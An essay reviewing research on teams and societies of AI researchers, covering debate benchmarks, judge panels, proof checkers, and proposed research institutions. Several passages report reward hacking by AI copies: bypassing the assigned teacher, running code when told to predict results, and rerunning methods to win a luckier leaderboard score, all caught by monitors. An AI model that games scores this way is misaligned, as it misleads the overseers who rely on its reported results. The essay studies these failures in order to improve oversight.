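*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compares three-agent teams built from models of similar size. Teams that mixed models only occasionally beat the best single-model team. In one set of results, the worst single-model team averaged 29.3, the mixed team 61.9 and the best single-model team 62.6. *M3MAD-Bench* concludes that mixing gives no substantial improvement, which is fair if you know which model is best. If you don't, a mixed team seems the safer choice, because in these results it scored within a point of the best single-model team and far above the worst.

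All of these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may argue better. Better debate methods may also help. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes one that passes on only the answers that differ most from each other and from the majority, so that a correct minority answer is at least considered, and reports that this raises accuracy in small models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* notes that debate has done best when one side has information the other lacks. Two copies that have read the same documents have little to teach each other, so a planner may get more out of a debate by giving the copies different evidence than by giving them different opinions.

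### Panels of judges and assigned dissent

Debate also affects variety when there is no right answer. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares three ways for a team of different models to do open-ended creative work: a vote without debate, ordinary debate, and a modified debate that assigns each agent a "cognitive lens", a perspective to work from. Each table cell gives the results for two settings.

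| | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 79.2 and 78.8 | 3.41 and 2.89 |
| Ordinary debate | 85.6 and 84.1 | 3.29 and 2.63 |
| Debate with assigned perspectives | 84.3 and 84.2 | 3.91 and 3.08 |

Ordinary debate improved the work but made it less varied, even though the agents were different models. The modified debate kept nearly all of the improvement and produced more variety than the vote did. This is good evidence that assigned perspectives can produce different ideas, but it doesn't show that they catch errors. Giving an agent an opinion hardly changed its estimates in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, so a copy told to object may still miss the flaw that the other copies missed.

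Asaria and colleagues score research proposals with three AI judges. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, one whether the work is worth its cost, and one whether the project is worth the risk. On average, the method and value judges scored within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, and the boldness judge scored about twelve points lower. Because the judges were assessing different things, these differences don't show whether all three would overlook the same flaw. Asaria and colleagues compare a uniform panel to human reviewers who all come from a single school, and regard their three personas as a minimum.

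Using AI judges from several companies should reduce the favoritism that judges show toward models like themselves. The judges would still share many errors, because the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured was only a few percentage points lower for models from different companies than for models from the same company.

### Checks that do not depend on opinion

An experiment can contradict every copy at once, and so can a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the proof language Lean has made results in theoretical computer science much easier to check. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

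*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested a check of this kind in a simulated mining settlement. A ledger recorded the settlement's true state and blocked any action that this state did not allow. The researchers fed the inhabitants a false report from a source they trusted. The inhabitants believed it and tried to act on it 5,455 times, about 900 times per run, and the ledger blocked every attempt.

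The false report never entered the settlement's record, but the inhabitants went on believing it because the programs that controlled them could not learn from a refusal. A real AI researcher would need that ability. Scientists also have no ledger of the true state of the world. They rely on instruments, and every copy of a model might choose the same unsuitable one, just as Palmer chose an unsuitable stain.

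Experiments outside computing are also slow and expensive. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a drought-resistant crop has to grow through real seasons and a drug trial needs volunteers, however quickly an AI model can propose new crops and drugs. They expect the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the proposals.

Even automatically scored work needs checking. In the April study, one copy found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak teacher. On a coding task, a copy that was supposed to predict whether programs worked ran them instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. Its researchers also tried one of the copies' better methods on a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system, and saw no significant improvement. The method had apparently exploited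 features of the small models and data the copies used to develop it, and more copies working in the same setting would probably not have discovered this.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that people are needed as critics even if AI becomes more accurate than they are. A good record in familiar subjects does not guarantee that a model will stay accurate in new ones or pursue human aims. Checking whether it does can't rest wholly on the model, and they think it requires people who understand the research well enough to reject it. Those people have to keep practicing and train successors. Heidari and Mohseni would let society use a result that nobody can yet explain, as doctors did with anesthesia, but would label it "verified but not yet understood".

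They admit that understanding results that already work takes effort away from finding new ones. Scale is also a problem. The copies in the August study proposed 1,601 methods, more than people could check by rerunning them. Each copy had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, much as in a registered report, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. The monitor that checked the code for forbidden shortcuts was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers it checked.

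### Two designs for institutions of AI researchers

Asaria and colleagues have built a research community of AI agents, while Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a market. The two designs handle credit, sharing and review differently.

| | *A Society of Researchers* | *Agentic Economies* |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Computing time, granted before the work | Payments, mostly after others use or confirm the work |
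| Sharing | A common library and conferences at intervals | Open basic data, with a price on valuable data and failed experiments |
| Review | Three AI judges before funding, skeptics afterward | Forecasts by AI critics beforehand, paid replication afterward |
| Status | Running, but not compared with alternatives | A proposal |

In Research City, a running society of AI agents, a few hundred lead agents compete for computing time, and each winner directs a group of about a hundred others. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget but does not tell any agent what to work on. Lead agents may decline to propose anything if they explain why. Some are supposed to be mavericks and others followers, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model. Skeptics propose replications, compete for funding like everyone else and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Asaria and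 colleagues keep the two groups apart because critics tend to conform under pressure from their peers. The conferences are spaced out so that agents can try different approaches before they all hear which one is ahead, which applies Zollman's idea of transient diversity.

A grant provides computing time for a test whether or not the claim passes, so a negative result doesn't reduce a lab's computing time. This improves on the priority rule. But agents also have reputations, and the designers haven't decided whether a well-run study with a negative result should count as a success.

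The society's main result so far concerns a way to build a language model by enlarging a smaller, trained one. One lab measured a small gain but could not say whether to count the computing used to train the smaller model. Another lab, which had no stake in the answer and had not been assigned the question, proposed to rebuild everything from the start and count all the computing. It found a gain more than twice as large, equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30 percent less computing. Several labs that had never exchanged a message also tested the claim, and they don't all agree. The mayor has now offered funding to settle the dispute.

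That disagreement is encouraging, since there would have been no dispute if everyone had made the same error. But nobody outside the society has reviewed its papers. In another project, an agent found a different lab's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results, so a reader would have counted one experiment as two. Asaria and colleagues also haven't compared the society with a central planner or with unorganized agents given the same resources, so nobody knows yet whether it works because of its institutions.

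Tomašev and colleagues address the waste that occurs when AI researchers at different companies repeat each other's failures. They suspect that similar models will choose similar dead ends. Negative results are hard to sell, because a buyer who hears that a chemical failed as a catalyst no longer needs to pay for the information. Among other solutions, they propose a public list of coded fingerprints of past experiments. An agent can use the list to learn that somebody has already run its experiment, but it has to pay to see the result.

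They would also hold back part of a discoverer's earnings until an independent laboratory had reproduced the finding. The agents who audit the work would not know whose it was, to prevent deals between auditors and discoverers. If the replication failed, everyone who had built on the finding would get a notice. This is sensible, because papers that fail to replicate are still cited for years.

Several parts of the market could backfire. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that paying for negative results invites worthless experiments, and that the deposits they propose to discourage this would favor rich institutions. They also cite a study in which records of past failures sped up AI agents but kept them from revisiting ideas that might have worked under slightly different conditions. An auditor who doesn't know the discoverer cannot collude with it, but if both are copies of one model, the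 auditor may still make the same mistake. Charging for data also departs from Merton's communalism. This may be worth it for companies that would otherwise publish nothing, but someone who owns all the copies doesn't need to make them buy data from each other.

### Could copies correct errors better than people do?

There is a good case that copies of one AI model could catch each other's errors. Copies can post all their code and data, including the details that human scientists keep back. They have no careers to protect, so they should find it easier than a professor would to admit a mistake. They also make replication cheap. The copies in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers on which they trained models, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

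The limited evidence on sharing is favorable, since removing the forum seemed to hurt. The evidence on vanity is mixed. The agents in *The Cost of Consensus* gave up correct answers too easily, and science has sometimes needed stubborn people like Priestley. Copies can also cut corners without caring about their reputations. A monitor judged that the copies in the August study had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, a copy had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one copy described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The copies had no careers to advance, but they were tempted by a leaderboard to do something much like what human scientists do when they report only the studies that worked. Working in a team doesn't necessarily keep agents honest either. Anthropic summarizes another study as finding that teams of AI agents produce more effective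 but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

The strongest part of the case is that copies can repeat far more studies than people can, at least for research done on computers. Suppose a field has accepted 1,000 findings, of which 100 are false. Sixty of the false ones are flukes, and the other 40 come from a mistake that every copy makes. People have the resources to repeat 50 of the studies. If they choose at random and make no errors, they will find about five of the false findings. Copies can repeat all 1,000 with new data, so they will find all 60 flukes but miss the other 40 because they make the same mistake again.

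The copies find far more errors than the people, even though their own errors overlap as much as possible. With these numbers, they would find more as long as more than five of the 100 false findings were flukes. But 40 false findings would remain among the 940 that passed, each now with a successful replication, and more copies would not find them. If people then repeated 50 of the 940, they would find about two errors instead of five. They would probably be tempted to conclude that their checks were no longer worth the money, even though the copies could never have found those two errors.
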